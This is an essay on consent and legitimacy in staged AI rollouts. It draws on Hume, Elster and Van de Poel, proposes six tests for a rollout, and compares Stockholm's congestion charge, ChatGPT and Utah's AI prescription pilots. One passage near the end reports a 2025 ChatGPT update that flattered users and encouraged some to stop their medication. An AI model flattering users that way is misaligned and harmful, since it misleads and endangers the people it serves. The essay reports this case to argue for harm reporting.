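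For Hume, the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who reads about ChatGPT and then signs up is in a similar position. A WhatsApp user who finds a chatbot in her search bar one morning is more like Hume's passenger, who was carried onto a ship asleep and would die if he jumped off. But she could leave WhatsApp and lose only some contact with her family. Tacit consent should count for less when leaving is harder.

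### What can justify a system without consent?

Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it had almost never existed. Many of his contemporaries admired the Revolution of 1688 as government by consent, but Hume pointed out that a majority of seven hundred people had decided it for nearly ten million. He did not conclude that governments were illegitimate. He thought people should obey them mainly because society could not survive without them.

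Hume's alternative to consent was necessity, and society managed without chatbots until very recently. His argument therefore doesn't support an AI company that might say chatbots don't need consent because so little else in public life rests on it.

Representative government is more practical than asking everyone. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8* explains that, for Locke, people who choose to live in a society tacitly agree to obey tax laws that a majority's representatives pass. Legislatures and agencies approve medicines and power stations without asking each citizen, and it would be unreasonable to demand a referendum on every AI product. A decision by a legislature, or by an agency acting under its laws, can be public consent, but only to what the legislature had reason to think it was approving. When Denmark's parliament approved a database for serious crimes, for example, it did not agree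 to one for burglary.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a useful system may still lack authorisation. He wants institutions that people already recognise to make the rules for AI, give reasons people can follow, and let people challenge decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, gives reasons and hears appeals. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power.

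Abiri less convincingly defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. By that standard, Hume's usurper becomes legitimate once the nation gets used to him, and a chatbot could become legitimate in the same way. Abiri's three conditions are more useful than his definition because an outsider can check them without relying on attitudes that the system may have shaped.

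### Should the earlier or the later preference count?

Suppose most people oppose a system before it arrives and support it three years later. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained why the later preference may not deserve automatic deference. People can form what he called adaptive preferences by adjusting their wants to the options they have, usually without noticing, like the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if limits on their choices had produced those wants.

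The same doubt applies to the earlier preference. People who opposed the system before it arrived may have done so because they had adjusted to life without it. Someone who said in 2021 that she had no use for a chatbot could have been dismissing something she couldn't have. Critics and companies therefore can't assume that a poll shows the public's true will, whether it was taken before the launch or today.

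The best defence of the later judgement is that it is better informed. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that the people best able to compare two pleasures are those who have experienced both. Similarly, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in 1972 described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise, and called this "future-oriented consent". But the treatment may produce the approval. If a cult brainwashes a recruit into being grateful, his gratitude doesn't justify what the cult did.

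Exposure can also remove the alternatives without changing anyone's mind. A few years after the imaginary housing office stopped replacing its caseworkers, residents say they prefer the AI to waiting two months for a caseworker. Their answer is sensible and well informed, but the wait is that long only because so few caseworkers are left, and the residents might still have preferred the old office to the AI.

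Elster suggested a way to distinguish learning from adaptation. Suppose a man who likes the country moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he moves back and prefers the country again, his preferences are probably just following his surroundings. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something. Stockholm nearly ran this test when it switched off its congestion charge before the vote on it. Apple did something similar when it asked iPhone users about tracking, and much of the apparent agreement disappeared. An AI company could remove a feature from a random group of users for two months and then ask whether they wanted it back.

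A large majority is better evidence that the public has judged correctly when people judge independently. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem on how reliable majorities are. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. People who share a bias towards the status quo do not judge independently, so the size of their majority is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, both before and after a launch.

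In law, if an agent signs a contract without permission, her client can later ratify it, either by saying so or by keeping the benefits. Courts generally don't count this as ratification if the client didn't know the important facts, and keeping a benefit normally doesn't count if he couldn't give it back. For example, a homeowner who goes on living in her house after a builder repairs the roof uninvited has not agreed to the repairs, because she can't return them. Many AI features are closer to the roof repair than to the contract, because users can't easily give them up.

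### New technology as an experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because some of its effects can only be learned through use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapted the principles of medical research ethics into 16 conditions for deciding whether such an experiment is acceptable.

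Some of Van de Poel's conditions concern safety. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid lock-in, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions concern the people affected. They should be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve it. Van de Poel also asks for a fair distribution of risks and benefits, protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm.

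Medical researchers usually need consent from every participant, but he does not require every person affected by a technology to agree to it, because one objector could then stop any technology with collective effects. Approval by a legitimate body partly serves the purpose that individual consent serves in medicine.

The developers' argument for gradual release fits his safety conditions fairly well, since they also want to learn from small steps. It does much less to meet his conditions about who approves the experiment and who can leave it.

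### Six tests for a rollout

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any staged rollout:

1. Do people get notice before each stage, while objecting can still make a difference?
2. Has somebody decided in advance what to measure and what results would stop the rollout?
3. Can people opt out without losing something they need?
4. Could someone remove the system and undo most of the harm?
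5. Does anyone independent of the developer gather or check the evidence?
6. Is there a point at which voters or a public body can end the rollout?

Stopping conditions help prevent normalization among officials. If a city decides before launch that it will withdraw an AI system that wrongly refuses more than 2% of applicants, officials can't easily decide later that 4% is normal.

A decision point works best if permission expires unless someone renews it. Supporters then have to argue for the system again, whereas open-ended permission leaves the burden of proof on its opponents. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes expiry clauses for cities' contracts with AI suppliers, along with fresh approval after major updates.

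### Utah's AI prescriptions

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI under relaxed rules. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, also from the office, describes the aim as gathering evidence over 12 months before the state makes permanent changes.

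The first prescribing pilot began in December 2025. The start-up Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but a human doctor had to issue the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that doctors would check the AI's work in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

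In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that prescription renewals are not low-risk paperwork, because a patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue.

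The office's status report on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, was reassuring about safety. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Where the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. During the pilot, the state and the company also changed what data they collected, starting with safety and leaving economic and public health effects for later. That was a reasonable order, but it makes the pilot harder to judge by standards set in advance.

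Utah let an AI issue first prescriptions in October 2026, before the renewal pilot's 12-month agreement ended. Nolla Health's app offers adults topical treatments for non-severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

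Utah's move from AI renewals to first prescriptions for acne creams looks like the kind of small step that critics fear. In January, defenders of AI renewals could point out that a human doctor always made the first decision, but by October that was no longer true of every AI prescription in the state. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the newest pilots could eventually provide care without human review. But acne creams carry less risk than many of the drugs in the first pilot, which included treatments for diabetes and depression, and the state negotiated a separate agreement for the creams.

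That agreement, the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has some unusually strong terms. Nolla may use the relaxed rules to offer only what is in its written proposal, which guards against function creep, though the parties can amend the proposal. The company may not sell patients' data, disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service, or imply that the state endorses its product. It must also give data to auditors the office has vetted.

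The stages themselves are a weaker safeguard, because ASCO AI in Oncology describes them by number of patients, not by a maximum error rate. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such error in 100 patients. Another 500 patients would almost certainly include one, but by then the AI would be issuing prescriptions before any doctor saw them.

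It is also unclear whether Utah has the power to authorise the pilot by itself. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### How three rollouts compare

| Test | Stockholm's trial and vote | ChatGPT | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before each stage | Yes | Partial: OpenAI announces new models, often on the day of release | Yes: the state has published the stages |
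| Measures and stopping conditions | Published aims and a fixed end date | OpenAI sets them and can change them | A fixed end date and stages based on patient numbers |
| Workable opt-out | Weak: many drivers had to pay | Good for most users, poor for other people it affects | Good: patients can see a doctor instead |
| Reversibility | High: the city switched the charge off | Falling as people and firms rely on it | High for the programme, lower for a harmed patient |
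| Independent evidence | Almost 30 evaluation reports | Some, but OpenAI holds most of the data | Auditors vetted by the state |
| Power to end the rollout | Voters, through a referendum that politicians honoured | No scheduled decision, though regulators can act under existing laws | State officials, when the 12 months end |

Stockholm scored poorly on opting out but had the strongest decision point, while Utah's pilot is close to the reverse. Strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on the other. A Utah patient who gets a poor acne cream bears most of the harm herself, so her choice to sign up does much to justify the pilot. Stockholm drivers could not opt out of a charge on every road into the city, so its justification depended more on the public vote.

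ChatGPT's users have a good way to opt out, but a teacher whose pupils use it to write essays can't opt out of the effects. ChatGPT therefore needs a collective decision more than the acne app does, but there has been less collective decision-making about it.

Utah's result could get worse if the app succeeds. If the app made treating ordinary acne unprofitable for dermatologists, patients could no longer realistically opt out by seeing a doctor, even if the contract stayed the same.

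### Can a small group consent for everyone?

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes consent assemblies as an alternative to asking each person to click a consent button. Few people read consent notices, one person's data often reveals things about others, and companies find new uses for data they have already collected. A consent assembly would be a randomly selected group that resembles the wider population. It would hear from different sides, discuss the matter, and decide whether to consent on everyone's behalf and on what conditions. One proposed use is deciding whether a company may train AI on people's data.

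Kyi and colleagues propose a design for such assemblies but have not tested it. Hume's complaint about seven hundred people deciding for ten million could be made against it. Assembly members would at least resemble the population, but the public would not have elected them and could not vote them out. Their authority would have to come from a legislature or a referendum.

Ireland has combined citizens' assemblies with referendums. In 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected members recommended legalising abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In 2024, voters rejected by large margins two amendments on family and care that came out of another assembly's work, though parliament had changed the assembly's wording. An assembly's approval therefore can't simply replace the public's.

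A government can set aside the public's proposals if the process doesn't end in a binding decision, as happened in France. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Assemblies have had much less effect on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Participants influenced how a product behaved, but not whether Anthropic would release it.

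Some researchers want AI to represent people in such discussions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing an imaginary budget for AI safety. Participants preferred having an AI agent argue on their behalf over giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, but most preferred to take part themselves. In separate tests with simulated people, agents had more influence if they were wordier or less cooperative. Public consent to AI would be hard to trust if it depended on these traits.

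Public reporting of harms has a better record of changing decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for a formal system for collecting individual reports and finding patterns in them. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Social media is a poor substitute because it favours problems that are funny or shocking, and a fault that affects only a few people may never spread.

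Reports of harm are evidence, not consent, but they can give a public body a reason to use its power to stop a rollout. In 1999, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health officials suspended their recommendation of the vaccine within a year of its approval, and the manufacturer withdrew it a few months later.

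### Would these tests block useful technology?

Tests like these can do harm, including to people who never get a helpful product. Suppose an AI tool for hospitals has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 1,000 deaths a year. A six-month trial would reveal which. If the tool is good, delaying it by six months means 500 people die whom it would have saved. Since there is an 80% chance that the tool is good, the expected loss from the delay is 400 lives.

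The trial's benefit depends on how long hospitals would take to remove a bad tool. If they would need five years, the trial prevents an expected 1,000 deaths and is clearly worth the delay. If they could remove the tool within a year, the trial prevents only 200, and immediate release is better. Regulators should therefore demand the most from systems that will be hard to remove, and much less from a harmless feature that can be switched off.

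The tests also do not require the public to approve a technology before anyone has tried it. Stockholm's voters might well have rejected the charge in advance, but they got to decide after a trial.

Another objection is that decision points give minorities a veto. Majority votes don't. In Stockholm, the 47% of voters who opposed the charge could not block it. The risk is greater at public hearings, where a few determined people can fill the room. Selecting an assembly's members at random reduces the risk because they don't choose themselves.

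Some people would rather leave these decisions to experts, who are better placed to judge whether an acne treatment works but have no special authority on how much privacy a society should give up for convenience. Steingrüber and Baum, who discuss what values AI systems should follow, suspect that neither experts nor democratic procedures are enough alone and favour combining them. Utah partly does this, but its medical board's letter shows that experts can object without the power to stop a pilot.

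Majorities can also consent too easily to harms that fall on other people. However much public support police facial recognition has, people it misidentifies, such as Shaun Thompson, still need a way to challenge the mistake and get compensation.
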